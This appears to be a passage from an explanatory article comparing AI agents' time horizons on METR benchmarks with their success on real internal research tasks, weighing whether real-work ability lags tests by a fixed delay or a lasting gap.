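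Tasks that require judgment and have no score seem harder still for models. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the models designed evaluations METR's staff found useless and were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Similarly, agents used by Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering for two research papers, but the original authors rejected the papers the agents wrote.

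The largest body of evidence comes from AI companies' records of their own work. From these records, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. He adjusted OpenAI's own figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times his OpenAI figure and 41 times his Google figure. He concludes that the tests badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap between test results and real work is growing.

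Part of the 33-fold gap probably comes from whose time is counted. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while a company's own staff are familiar with its tasks. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. Dividing 33 by those numbers leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times. The correction is rough because it rests on a few tasks at one organisation, but it suggests that most of Naam's gap could come from timing different people.

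His claim that the gap is growing depends on the chosen success rate. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's figures for unaided success on its own research tasks, with each range of lengths represented by its middle on a logarithmic scale, gives the following horizons:

| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
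| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than on METR's tests. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. So agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks but may still fail surprisingly often at short ones.

The 80% figures are less certain, because the formula has to be extended far below the two-hour tasks the data came from, but they are close to Naam's number. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers who see an agent improving are likely to give it harder assignments of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

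Other evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research despite these failures. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Naam reports these findings but objects that Anthropic made METR remove the most important evidence from its published account. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

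### A delay or a lasting gap

One reading of this evidence is that open-ended ability follows bounded ability after a delay. If a model's horizon on real work is always k times shorter than on tests, and test horizons double every D months, then real work lags by

D × log₂ k months.

With a doubling time of four months, Naam's factor of 33 means a delay of about 20 months, and the corrected factor of 2 to 7 means roughly four to eleven months.

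The other reading is that tests leave out part of what makes work hard, and that progress on this part is slower or has stopped. The two readings lead to very different forecasts. In an example, Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. On that trend, 4.8 years after o1's release, a model would reach tasks that take a person a working month. This would happen only 0.6 years later if horizons on real work are half as long as the tests suggest, but 4.8 years later if they take twice as long to double.

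Several results support the view that performance on real work follows test scores after a delay. Success on METR's messier tasks rose as fast as on its tidier ones, OpenAI's 50% horizon has grown nearly as fast as test performance, and AI systems proved new theorems within about a year of winning contest medals. The next few models could also do many things that had once seemed to need judgment.

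The case for a lasting gap starts from the training experiments, which suggest that practice on checkable problems does little to improve an already good assistant at other tasks. Judgment, originality and reliability could then improve more slowly than test scores. The nearly flat 80% horizon, the unoriginal speedrun ideas and the useless evaluation designs all fit this account. The maintainers' reviews fit either account, because METR could not establish whether acceptance was falling further behind.

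The gap between test scores and open-ended work may also persist even if no particular kind of work stays in it for long. Once researchers find a way to score something the tests had missed, developers can train on it, and that part of the gap closes. Lean has had this effect on proofs, and a new test of code quality might do the same for the patches that maintainers rejected over style.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to give the same random sample of real projects to several generations of models and have experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them. They could then compare when the bounded and open-ended scores pass the same levels. Suppose models pass 50% on the bounded test one January and 80% the next. If the share of real work that experts accept reaches the same levels ten months after each date, the delay is constant. If the rise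 from 50% to 80% acceptance takes three years, the gap is widening. If acceptance levels off at 60%, the test is missing something important.

The existing records fall just short of this. METR's maintainers reviewed a fixed set of bugs, but only for five models released over little more than a year. OpenAI's figures cover many more tasks, but the tasks change every month and outsiders cannot inspect them. Epoch AI's list of 68 Erdős problems is fixed and public, so repeating the run on the same budget with each new model would show how quickly AI solves more than the first two.
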